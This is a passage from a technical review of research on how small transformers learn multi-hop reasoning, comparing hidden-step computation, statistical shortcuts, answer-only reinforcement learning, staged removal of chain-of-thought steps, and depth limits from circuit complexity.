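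Supervision at every step encourages guessing from statistical cues because it penalises the network for failing to give the answer before the necessary information could have arrived. On a longer path, only a cue can reduce that penalty at the first step. Chen argues that these early guesses then take up capacity the network needs for following paths. The effect of widening the network supports this argument. When only the final answer counted in training, widening raised average accuracy on paths longer than those in training from 75% to 87%. With full supervision at every step, that accuracy stayed at about 75%, although accuracy on the training questions rose.

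A single network can apparently use a cue at first and follow the path later. Judging by the averages, even the networks supervised at every step solved six- and eight-hop questions almost perfectly when they had enough steps. Their accuracy on 12-hop questions fell back to chance with more steps, so they didn't keep their early guess.

Sesodia and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra losses at intermediate layers helped a standard transformer. The graphs may explain the difference. Theirs was a single cycle, in which all nodes have the same degree, so an early loss could not reinforce the use of degree as a cue.

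### Position in place of a chain

Some features that a model can use instead of a chain are much more reliable than degree. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied transitive inference, which means inferring "A ranks above C" from "A ranks above B" and "B ranks above C". They trained two-layer transformers to compare neighbours in a ranking of seven images, A to G, then tested them on images further apart.

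When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the model stored it in its weights and could also compare images that weren't neighbours. It did better when the images were further apart, whereas a model that followed the chain would probably do worse because errors would build up over the extra hops. The model's final vectors were arranged largely by the distance between the two images in the ranking. It had apparently learned each image's position on a line and could compare two positions without going through the images in between.

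In a second experiment, the ranking changed with every prompt, and the prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs with their order. This model learned to find the queried pair in the prompt and copy its label. It was at chance on pairs that weren't in the prompt, except those that included A or G, the two ends of the ranking. The top image always ranks higher in the prompt and the bottom one always ranks lower, so pairs that include either can be answered without a chain.

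This can inflate a test score. Of the 15 pairs that aren't neighbours, nine include an end item. A model that got those nine right and guessed the other six would average 80% without combining two premises.

Whether a model can compare positions instead of following the chain also depends on the shape of the graph. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers to predict whether a path leads from one node to another in a fixed graph. The input was just the two nodes, so the graph had to be stored in the weights. In a grid whose edges all run up or to the right, a path exists exactly when neither coordinate of the goal is lower than the start's. On a 100-node grid of this kind, test accuracy was nearly perfect.

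Ten separate chains were harder. Accuracy was about 60% with 50 nodes in total and 80% with 100, and approached 100% only with 200 or more. The two lower figures are weak because at least two-thirds of the test pairs were unconnected, so a model could score 67% or more by always answering "no".

Two coordinates are enough to represent separate chains, although Roy and Saparov suggest that no simple set exists. For the chains A → B → C and D → E → F, A, B and C could go at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and D, E and F at (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Moving along a chain raises both coordinates, while moving between chains raises one and lowers the other. The same method works for ten chains. The difficulty must therefore lie in learning the coordinates, and the small graphs provide few examples to learn from. Ten chains of five nodes contain only 100 connected pairs, compared with 1,900 for ten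 chains of 20. The near-perfect scores on larger graphs could also come from coordinates, since accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model uses them or follows the chain.

### Controls that expose a cue

Balancing node degrees between correct and incorrect answers can be hard. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, gave four-layer models a graph, a start node and two candidate goals, only one of which could be reached from the start. They designed the graphs to contain no usable surface features, but the correct candidate still tended to have fewer incoming edges than the other.

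To see which models relied on the candidates' incoming edges, they built pairs of graphs that differed only in those edges, by redirecting one or two edges that weren't on the correct path. A model that answered directly and one that first processed six identical filler tokens both did much better when the correct candidate had fewer incoming edges. The change barely affected a model that wrote out the path.

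But that model relied on a different cue: it tended to pick the node with fewer incoming edges relative to outgoing ones. When Cheng and Zhang instead moved edges between the two nodes directly after the start, both the first node the model wrote and its final answer changed. The first step of a written chain can therefore be a guess, made at the same fork where Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed.

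Shuffling the premises removes cues based on where a fact appears in the prompt. It also makes the task harder, because the model now has to look up each variable by name, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model had been using a cue. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the pattern of errors is better evidence than the drop in accuracy.

Another control is to choose wrong answers that share a cue with the right one. Chen did this in a task about family relations, where each hop up to a parent counts as +1 and each hop down to a child as −1. One hop up and one down add up to 0, which stands for "sibling". The total has the same parity as the number of hops, so a model could reject many wrong answers from the chain's length alone. Chen therefore used wrong answers with the same parity as the right one, such as "grandparent" (+2) in place of "sibling", and also shuffled the sentences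 and added irrelevant ones. The looped network was still about 82% accurate on five-hop questions after 12 steps, but it was close to chance at nine hops.

After a single step, the model was already about 70% accurate on the five-hop questions. This resembles the early success in the graph task but is weaker evidence of a cue, because here every token could attend to every other. The graph result is convincing because an information barrier guaranteed that the network couldn't have seen most of the path. Lin and colleagues' limited attention window is a similar barrier. But a network with restricted attention may learn a different method from an ordinary one.

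Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found that the last few relations in a very long question can nearly determine the answer, which makes their model's apparent success at 80 hops hard to interpret. Researchers can check for shortcuts by looking for the intermediate node in the model's activations. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes a study in which this node was present when the model reasoned through it and absent when the model took a shortcut.

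### Whether models follow chains once the cues are gone

Defenders of hidden reasoning reply that cues reflect the training data, and that a model will follow the chain if nothing easier works. The most direct support comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained the same kind of two-layer transformer only on random graphs whose connections were at most nine hops long. This model succeeded on the two separate chains that the earlier model had failed on, and it did better on pairs of cliques, groups in which every node is connected to every other. In a one-layer version of the simplified transformer, the path part came to account for nearly all of the weights.

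A small share of connections longer than the networks' limit did no harm in the training graphs. But networks trained only on connections shorter than their limit failed to handle longer ones.

Removing the cues can also leave a model unable to learn the task. Abbe and colleagues trained models to tell whether two nodes were connected in graphs that were either one cycle of 2n nodes or two cycles of n nodes. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so a model must combine at least n edges to get any evidence. With n = 7, a model with ten million parameters learned nothing in 100,000 training steps. When the training data also included smaller cycles, it began to learn the n = 7 case within 30,000 steps. Writing out the path made the task easy. Frydenlund's models likewise needed to train on shorter versions of the path-star problem.

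Removing the cues from the training data isn't always necessary to keep a model from relying on them. Cheng and Zhang trained two further models on the same data, with the degree cues intact. Before answering, each model fed its final vector back in as the next input six times, without supervision on the intermediate steps. Changing the degrees had little effect on either model.

One of the two models had to answer from these vectors alone, without access to the prompt. The researchers swapped two edges in the graph so that the other candidate became the correct answer, then pasted a vector from a run on the changed graph into a run on the original. When the swap was near the start of the path, vectors from early steps could change the answer, but when it was further along, only vectors from later steps could, as one would expect if the model worked forward through the graph. This suggests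 that the architecture matters as well as the data.

All of these tests used small models and artificial graphs, and in almost all of them the graph was part of the input. The reply is harder to test when the model has learned the graph in its weights. Balancing node degrees doesn't stop a model from learning where each node lies. On a line or a grid, a model can then answer every held-out question correctly by comparing positions, without following any edges.

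## What models do when training leaves the steps open

A transformer trained on complete chains can lower its loss only by writing complete chains, so its output is weak evidence of what it would write if training didn't require every step. Researchers have relaxed that requirement by rewarding only the final answer, leaving steps out of the training chains, or removing the steps in stages until only the answer remains.

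### Rewarding only the last node

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues gave a transformer two separate chains of n nodes each. The prompt lists the edges in arbitrary order and ends with a start node on one of the chains. The model then writes nodes until it writes the last node of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if that node is on the same chain as the start node, and 0 otherwise. The nodes it writes on the way don't affect the reward.

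Suppose the chains are A–B–C–D–E and F–G–H–I–J, and the start is A. The model earns the same reward whether it writes B, C, D, E, writes E immediately, or moves back and forth along the chain before reaching E. Guessing between E and J earns half the reward on average. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough to answer all such questions without writing intermediate steps.

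The analysis is about policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. Whether it succeeds depends on how many training questions start near the end of a chain. If Q(i) is the probability that a question starts at the i-th node, the s-simplicity mass of the training data is

Q(n − s) + Q(n − s + 1) + … + Q(n − 1).

The s-simplicity mass is the probability that the start is at most s hops from the end. With 12-node chains and all 11 possible starts equally likely, the 4-simplicity mass is 4/11, or about 0.36.

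The positive theorem assumes that a share c of the training questions start within some fixed number of hops, s, and that all the others start further away than a fixed fraction a of the chain length. In symbols, the s-simplicity mass and the ⌈an⌉-simplicity mass both equal c, with c above zero. Then, for any ε, there is a training time

t = O(n² / (cε²))

at which every token the model writes is the next node on the chain with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any start, including distances that never occurred in training. The guarantee is per hop. To get a whole chain right with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to set ε = δ/n, which raises the bound to O(n⁴ / (cδ²)). The gap between near and far starts is probably an artefact of the proof, since training also worked without it in experiments.

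The negative theorem covers training data in which no question starts within ⌈an⌉ hops of the end. There is then a positive constant κ, independent of n, such that

TV(outputs at time t, outputs at time 0) < ε for every t < ε²e^(κn).

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. The model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

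### Why near starts make the difference

The proofs turn on long jumps, which are moves that change the distance to the end of the chain by two or more. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. If h is the probability of at least one long jump, and S is the probability of finishing at the right end without one, the expected reward is

(1 − h)S + h/2.

Suppose an untrained model moves forward half the time and makes a long jump the other half. From one hop away, its average reward is 0.75. From ten hops away, it avoids a jump only once in 1,024 attempts, and its average reward is 0.5005. Lowering the chance of a jump from 50% to 49% raises the reward by 0.005 at one hop but by only about 0.0001 at ten, so the policy gradient is close to zero if training uses only distant starts.

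Near starts provide a usable signal, and what the model in the theorem learns from them carries over to distant starts. It treats all nodes alike, so the same few weights control the first and last hops. Once these weights make long jumps rare, distant starts begin to provide a signal too.

### What the theorem leaves out

The result shows that a model can learn to write complete chains without ever seeing one. It is weaker evidence that models tend to write complete chains rather than take shortcuts, because the rival solution in the analysis is a longer walk. In that solution, the model mostly steps backward, sometimes steps forward and almost never leaves its chain. It may write thousands of nodes, but it eventually reaches the right end and earns a reward close to 1. Policy gradient training leads to the direct walk instead, probably because each extra step adds another chance of a long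 jump. The theorem also assumes that the model starts out more likely to step forward than backward, which favours the direct walk.

This model had no faster method available. It has one attention layer and gives both end nodes the same score unless the current node is right next to one of them, so it can't identify the correct end from a distance. The chains are also equally long and their ends have the same number of edges, which removes the usual statistical cues.

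A deeper network could follow short chains in hidden steps, as sometimes happened with an answer-only loss in the D3 experiment. A model could also rely on a cue instead of following the chain. In the random graphs that Abbe and colleagues used, counting edges at the two ends gave the right answer about 80% of the time. A model that followed five-hop chains with 90% accuracy per hop, and ended up at a random end after any mistake, would get an average reward of about 0.795. This is far more than it would get by guessing blindly, but slightly less than it would get by using such a cue. Policy gradient might therefore settle on the cue before the model could follow the chain reliably. Ran-Milo and colleagues did not test this.

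### Answer-only reward in practice

The experiments used one-layer models without most of the theorem's assumptions, with tiny random initial weights and sampled outputs. With all starts equally likely, the models answered every test question correctly on chains of four and eight nodes, and 99.3% on chains of 12. They wrote every node in order on 100% of the four-node questions, 99.3% of the eight-node questions and 94.2% of the 12-node questions, so about 5% of the 12-node questions had a correct answer but no clean chain.

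Another model was trained only on starting points within four hops of the end of a 12-node chain. It correctly answered every test question from up to 11 hops away, always node by node, and did better than the model trained on all distances. These tests capped the output at about one token more than the length of the chain. If the cap also applied in training, long detours could not have earned a reward, and the models' preference for direct walks would be less surprising.

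Near starts, or their equivalent, also mattered for larger models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with three billion parameters, had to solve systems of equations with 15 variables that could each be 0 or 1. The reward depended on the final answer and the output format. When all the training questions needed 14 dependent steps, the model's accuracy on new 14-step questions was 52.9%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy on those questions was 96.2% when the training questions needed anywhere from 1 to 14 steps, and 91.6% when they needed at most nine. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the accuracies with the same three kinds of training set were 50.2%, 99.3% and 98.6%, respectively.

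Variety alone can't explain the improvement. In a control experiment, Qwen always trained on three levels of difficulty, but its accuracy was 96.8% when two of the levels were easier and 52.9% when all three were near the maximum.

On questions with a single chain of dependencies, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions from Qwen as tracing back from the target and then computing forward. But Qwen had learned from ordinary text before this training, and the prompt told it to show its reasoning, so the result is much better evidence of which steps it writes than of whether it would write any without being asked. The reward was also weaker than the one Dai and colleagues used, which checked for real edges and helped models recover lost steps.

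### Training chains with steps missing

An easier way to get models to omit steps is to delete steps from the training chains. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write the state of an automaton after each input. Each state is a node in a graph, and each input determines which edge to follow. They deleted each intermediate state with some probability and always kept the final one.

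If each state is deleted with probability 0.3, the next state in the training string is the one after the next input 70% of the time, after two inputs 21% of the time, and after three inputs 6.3% of the time. To minimise its loss, a model has to be able to compute all three states and give each a suitable probability.

Probes found the states one, two and three steps ahead at the position where the model was about to write its next token, so the same model had learned transitions of all three lengths. These results come from the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues didn't count how often the model skipped a state in its written output.

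Probes could read the nearest state in the earliest layers and the furthest in the latest. When the researchers suppressed the nearest state, the probe's score for the next one fell almost to zero at every deletion rate they tried. So the model seems to compute the state it leaves out and use it in later layers. The missing node becomes a hidden step, whereas in path compression the model skips to a node that no edge leads to.

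Training data also affected how much the models relied on the states they had written. When a model was trained on error-free chains, replacing the last written state with a false one reduced its accuracy on the next state to 1.7%. A model trained on chains containing such errors was 89.6% accurate, apparently because it could recover the true state from its activations at the previous step.

### How fine the written steps are

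Even a chain that looks complete can leave out part of the work. *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of writing the steps for questions such as "A=1, B=2+A, C=3+B, D=2, C?". It used T5 and BART, which had already been trained on ordinary text. The training questions needed one to five equations and the test questions up to 12.

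One comparison tested models that wrote the chain all at once, one step at a time or one token at a time, with each piece added to the input before the next. All three did better than a model that wrote only the answer. Of the three, one step at a time worked best and all at once worked worst. On 12-step questions, the all-at-once models wrote chains that were too short, apparently because they had learned the typical length of the training chains as well as the steps.

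The other comparison was about which steps to write. The shortest chain contains only the equations that the answer needs. A backward chain starts from the target, traces its dependencies to a known value, and then solves the equations in order. An exhaustive chain solves every equation it can until it reaches the target. When T5-base wrote one step at a time, its answers were correct this often:

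| Equations needed | Shortest chain | Backward chain | Exhaustive chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 77.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The shortest chain did worst because the model has to work out which equations lead to the target before it writes the first one, and its training chains never show how to do this. The path-star task has the same difficulty at its first node. The model can write out this search in a backward chain, and it doesn't need to search at all if the chain is exhaustive.

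Aoki and colleagues found two kinds of error in 32 wrong answers to 12-step questions under the shortest chain. In just over half, the model miscopied an equation. In the rest, it skipped the copying step and assigned the variable an arbitrary value. Both errors almost disappeared with the longer chains. Models can therefore skip steps that the training chains always include, because a hidden part of the task is too hard. The longer chains didn't help models that wrote everything at once, so added detail alone wasn't enough.

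### Removing the steps in stages

Some researchers want a model to stop writing its steps because answering directly is much faster. An early method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a teacher model on written steps, then trained another network to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question alone. A student model used these predicted states to answer directly.

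Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this with a simpler procedure that needs only one model. The model first learns to write all the steps. The experimenters then remove tokens from the beginning of the written chain, a few at a time, and continue training. With the question x, the step tokens z₁ to z_m, the answer y and s tokens removed so far, the loss is

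−log P(y, z_(s+1), …, z_m | x).

For the walk from A to E, the training strings would change like this:

| Stage | Output | Hops to the first output node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B C D E | 1 |
| 1 | C D E | 2 |
| 2 | D E | 3 |
| 3 | E | 4 |

Each stage makes the first output one hop harder and leaves the others unchanged. A model trained on direct answers from the start has to learn all four hops at once, which is the problem Frydenlund identified in the path-star task.

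The difference was very large when GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers, learned to multiply:

| Digits in each number | Written steps | Direct training | Distillation | Staged removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | – | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | – | 99% |

The written solution for nine digits has 246 tokens, so the 12-layer model can't have replaced each token with its own layer. It answered 11 times as fast as the model that wrote out the steps. With 11 digits, it could no longer drop every step, but it stayed above 70% accuracy after dropping enough to run four times as fast. On the GSM8K math problems, the larger model Mistral 7B reached 51% accuracy after the steps were removed in stages, compared with 38% after direct training and 68% with written steps.

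The method is fragile. Training on seven-digit numbers failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight. It also failed if they didn't reset the optimiser after each removal, or if they left out a small random variation in the number of tokens removed. On nine-digit numbers, they did two runs that differed only in their random seed, and one succeeded and the other failed.

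Removing steps from the end of the chain worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because late steps depend on earlier ones, which leaves the model only a few positions in which to compute them, while the computation of early steps can be spread over the whole question. Another possible reason is that the difficult computation stays at one position when steps are removed from the beginning, but moves at every stage when they are removed from the end.

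### Two proofs with different hidden computations

Staged removal doesn't determine what happens to the steps inside the network. Two proofs from 2026 show this, since they cover nearly the same task but arrive at different computations. The task is parity on a hidden set of bits. The model receives a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among k of them is odd or even. The input doesn't indicate which k bits count, and gradient-based training has great difficulty finding them from the answers alone.

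Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, arrange the k bits in a tree. With 16 bits, the written steps give the parities of eight pairs, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and finally the answer. Each stage of training removes one level of the tree from the written steps, so training takes log₂ k stages, or four in this case. They prove that a transformer with log₂ k layers learns the task this way from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The first layer computes the parities of the pairs, the second those of the groups of four, and so on. This is parallel composition, and the model still computes internally every step it was first trained to write out.

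In the experiment, a four-layer model was 100% accurate on 30-bit inputs with 16 relevant bits, and each layer attended to the two values it had to combine. But the model's design largely imposes this arrangement. Fixed gates restrict each layer to its own level of the tree, a special attention mask lets each position draw only on lower levels, and blank tokens mark the place of every deleted step. The proof shows that training can find the right bits, but an ordinary transformer might not organise them by level.

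Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove a similar result for a simplified single-layer transformer. Each written step is the parity of the relevant bits so far, and each stage removes one step from the beginning, so the model only has to find one more relevant bit at a time. In their experiment with 20 bits, nine of them relevant, the model chooses from at most 20 candidates at each stage. Searching from scratch would mean choosing from 167,960 possible sets of nine.

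The finished model uses the counting method that Liu and colleagues described for parity, so it doesn't internally compute the running parities it used to write. The network's design makes this easier because a fixed function converts totals into parities, but the result shows that a model can learn from written steps and end up with a method that doesn't use them.

### Which tasks allow removal, and what width and depth change

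Tsilivis and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, mainly on counters. A counter starts from a given state, adds one input at a time and wraps around at n, as a clock does at 12. With four layers and 15 to 25 inputs, training on complete chains worked and direct training failed. Staged removal often worked, but each run either learned the task or stayed at chance. In one comparison on three counters, removing steps from the beginning succeeded about a third of the time, while removing them from the end never did.

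Staged removal also worked when the inputs were permutations of three objects, where order matters. It even worked in some one-layer models, which can't go through 25 states one after another. In shallow networks, the best schedule kept states at regular intervals and widened the intervals at each stage, so the model was trained on progressively longer jumps.

Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers and about the same number of parameters. The wide, shallow ones succeeded most often. The 25-layer ones did poorly, although they should do well on 25 inputs if the written steps moved into successive layers. This suggests that the models compute many steps in parallel, but deep networks can also be harder to train. All these models used the same learning rate, which may not have suited the deepest ones, as with the 32-layer transformer that Sesodia and colleagues trained.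 The wider networks also often had more attention heads, which helped separately.

Counters that wrap around at a prime number were unexpectedly harder, so 11 and 13 were harder than 14, 15 and 16. A possible reason is that a network can count modulo 15 by keeping separate counts modulo 3 and modulo 5, which together determine the answer. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the width a transformer needs for this grows with the sum of the number's prime-power factors. The sum is 8 for 15 and 9 for 14, but 11 and 13 can't be split. However, 16 can't be split either, because its only prime-power factor is 16 itself, so the theorem doesn't explain why that counter was easier.

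### Unfamiliar inputs after the steps are gone

Models that answered directly after staged removal were much less reliable on unusual inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained their models on inputs drawn evenly from all possible values, then tested them on inputs that were mostly large. Models that wrote complete chains lost little or no accuracy. Models put through staged removal failed this test far more often, even when they were almost perfect on ordinary inputs. In two runs tracked through training, accuracy on the unusual inputs declined as the chain got shorter. Extra layers helped with parity but didn't fix the problem on the two other counters tested.

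The likely reason is that the test inputs add up to a total the model has rarely seen. For example, if a counter wraps around at 5 and takes 25 inputs from 0 to 4, the inputs add up to about 50 in training, with a standard deviation of about 7. In the test they add up to about 80, which almost never happens in training. A model that adds all the inputs before finding the remainder has seen hardly any such totals. A model that writes each state adds only one input to one state at a time, and it has seen every such combination. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in transformers that counted the ones in a sequence.

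Training on a mixture of chain lengths avoids part of this loss. Tsilivis and colleagues trained models on all the stages in random order. A token in the prompt gave the length of the answer, so a single model could answer directly or write the full chain. When it wrote the full chain, it handled unusual inputs better than a model at the end of staged removal, which had lost that ability. *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also trains models to leave out steps, and Tsilivis and colleagues place it among methods that aim mainly at faster answers.

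### When a complete chain is the easiest solution

The evidence suggests that models write complete chains under two conditions. The first is that the training strings contain every step, including any search needed to choose the next one. The second is that the reward depends only on the answer and writing the chain is the easiest way to do better than guessing. This second condition requires enough questions with few hops. In these experiments, it also occurred alongside either a network that couldn't answer directly or a prompt that asked for reasoning.

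Small transformers leave out intermediate steps when the training chains omit them, when the experimenter gradually removes them, or when writing the chain requires a search that the chain doesn't show and the model can't do. The model still computes the missing steps internally in only some of these cases. Rewarding only the answer doesn't by itself favour leaving out steps, because a short output has no advantage over a long one. A penalty for each written token would give shorter outputs an advantage.

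None of these studies has fairly tested, with a reward for the answer alone, whether a model writes out the steps when it could instead follow them internally or rely on a statistical cue. Such a test would need a network deep enough to follow short chains internally, a cue of known accuracy, and no instruction to write anything before the answer. Varying the cue's accuracy from 50% to 100% would show the level at which the model stops writing the chain.

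## How the answer changes with chain depth

For a chain of 16 hops, a model that follows one hop per layer in hidden steps needs 16 layers, plus one to pair up the edges if the graph is in the prompt. A model that joins hops into longer segments, doubling the distance covered each round, needs four rounds. A model that writes out its steps needs only enough layers for a single hop, but it has to get all 16 steps right, which happens about 85% of the time if each step is 99% accurate.

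These differences hardly matter at two hops. At 100 hops, one method needs 100 layers, another needs seven rounds, and the third needs 100 written steps, which are all correct only 37% of the time. Results on two-hop questions are therefore weak evidence of what a model does with longer chains.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists study the limits of transformers by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more in one pass than a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed depth regardless of input length, and their number of gates grows only polynomially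 with that length. Each gate can read any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote. TC⁰ circuits can multiply numbers, sort a list and count the ones in a sequence, so they can also compute parity.

Some chained problems seem to need more layers as the chain gets longer. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction shuffles them. The cups have 120 possible arrangements, so tracking them means walking through a graph of 120 nodes, where each instruction picks the next edge. In 1986, Barrington proved that such problems are among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ circuits can't solve every problem in NC¹. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through arbitrarily many shuffles in one pass.

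This limit applies to chains that grow without bound, so it doesn't imply that a 12-layer model must fail at 16 hops or any other particular depth. It also doesn't rule out networks whose number of layers grows slowly with chain length, since parallel composition can combine 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds and a million in 20.

Writing out the steps also removes the limit, because the network runs again after every token it outputs, so the number of sequential stages grows with the length of the chain. To track the cups, the model only has to apply one shuffle per pass to the arrangement it has just written. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, two layers are enough to compute anything that a polynomial-size circuit can.

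### Why logarithmic depth is enough for connectivity

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) sorts graph problems by the number of layers and the vector width a transformer needs to solve them. Its proofs compare a transformer to a group of small-memory computers that exchange messages in rounds. If the computers can solve a problem in R rounds, a transformer can solve it with a number of layers proportional to R.

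Checking whether an edge exists takes one layer. Deciding whether two nodes in a graph with two-way edges are connected takes a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the graph's size. Intuitively, each node starts as its own group, and neighbouring groups merge in every round. If the groups at least double in size each time, ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 nodes. If a conjecture about parallel computing holds, fewer layers are not enough unless the vectors become much wider.

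One-way edges make the problem harder. For directed reachability and shortest paths, the logarithmic-depth construction needs vectors whose width grows slightly faster than the square root of the graph's size. A simple chain avoids this because each position has to store only the one node it leads to. In a branching graph, a position may have to store a set of reachable nodes, as in the search models that Saparov and colleagues analyzed.

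These results describe what a network can represent, and Sanford and colleagues stress that training may not find it. Their theory also assumes that the feed-forward part of each layer can compute any function of a single vector, which overstates what real networks can do. When they trained transformers with 60 million parameters from scratch, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 graphs raised accuracy from 92.9% to 98.0% on connectivity and from 57.4% to 97.1% on shortest paths. They take the shortest-path results as a sign that the task needs a very large model, but the 97.1% accuracy of a small one suggests otherwise. The test graphs may have been too small for the theoretical difference to matter.

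### How much data each extra hop requires

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, show how large the gap can be between what a model can represent and what it learns in training. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing out the intermediate steps. The models had to use facts stored in their weights. In the larger dataset, 500 people formed five tiers of 100, and each person had 20 relations, such as "instructor", to randomly chosen people in the next tier. The training data stated every fact separately and included some of the possible questions. The test used the remaining questions.

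The researchers started with 20,000 two-hop questions and multiplied that number for deeper chains. In a smaller dataset, with 250 people and ten relations, they started with 4,000. The table gives the smallest training set they tried that led to more than 80% accuracy:

| Dataset | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
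| Smaller | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Smaller | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| Larger | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Larger | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Larger | 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

On the larger dataset, a model trained on a million four-hop questions was 6.3% accurate, and one trained on two million was 100% accurate. Both had the same architecture, so the first model could have represented the solution but didn't learn it. On the smaller dataset, larger versions of GPT-2 needed as much data as the small version.

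Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. The growth is steep, but they tested only three chain depths and a few widely spaced training sizes, and the two-hop figures are starting points rather than measured minimums. The share of possible questions needed for training also fell with each added hop.

They attribute the growth to the number of combinations of relations, which multiplies by 20 with each added hop. When they allowed only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. But this change also effectively shortens the chain, because each start now always leads to the same person two hops later, and the model could learn that jump as a single fact.

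### One layer after another

Yao and colleagues found that the model that had learned four hops worked through the intermediate steps internally, in order. Using probes, they could identify all the intermediate people from the activations at the last position of the question. They then patched in activations from questions that differed in only one of these people. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people had an effect in later layers.

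Shallower networks had trouble with deeper chains. In preliminary runs on the smaller dataset, accuracy depended on the number of layers as follows:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The models needed one more layer than the number of hops to get above 90%. They had only as much training data as a 12-layer model needs, so more data might have helped the shallow ones.

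These results fit a network that follows one hop per layer better than one that doubles the distance covered with each layer. To double the distance, the network would have to merge two relations before identifying the starting person. Each relation is a table with an entry for every person, and a merged table is a lot to store in one vector. The automata that Liu and colleagues studied had few states, so their tables were much smaller.

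Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits per value, d is the width of the vectors and H is the number of attention heads per layer. In each question, the relations come before the start, so information about them has to reach the last four tokens through attention. The heads can deliver at most 4LpdH bits. For some sets of relations, k hops can combine into at least (3/2)^k different functions, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. The proof assumes that the start doesn't affect where the heads attend.

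The bound is far too weak to explain the experiment. For GPT-2 small, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit values, the bound is k divided by about 1.2 million, which requires only one layer for any chain in the study. The evidence for one extra layer per hop therefore comes from the experiment, while the theorem shows only that depth or width must eventually increase.

### Learning short chains first

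A curriculum, which introduces harder questions in stages, reduced the number of training questions needed nearly ninefold, from two million to 232,000. Yao and colleagues trained the model on 32,000 two-hop questions, then added 100,000 three-hop questions, and finally 100,000 four-hop ones. That was five times the original number of four-hop questions, compared with 100 times without the curriculum. The test questions contained none of the shorter training questions as parts.

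The order of the training questions also mattered. When the model saw the same questions mixed together from the start, it still needed two million four-hop questions. Without a curriculum, the layers for the first three hops all began to work around training step 17,000, whereas with a curriculum the layers for the early hops formed first and later stages built on them. Questions that start near the end of a chain play a similar role when the model is rewarded only for its answer. Even with the curriculum, the number of questions needed kept growing, from twice the original number at three hops to five times at four.

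### Looped models and the apparent success at 80 hops

A standard transformer has another problem when the graph is stored in its weights. It stores each fact in particular layers, and it can't use that fact for a hop it computes in later layers. A looped transformer reuses its layers, so the same facts are available for every hop.

Kohli and colleagues tested this on two-hop questions. The models learned 40,000 facts, but 5% of those facts never appeared in any two-hop training question. A standard eight-layer model never learned to combine these held-out facts with each other. It found the intermediate node only from layer 7 on, too late to look up the second hop. A model that ran four layers twice first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new questions about the other facts, and finally learned to combine the held-out facts.

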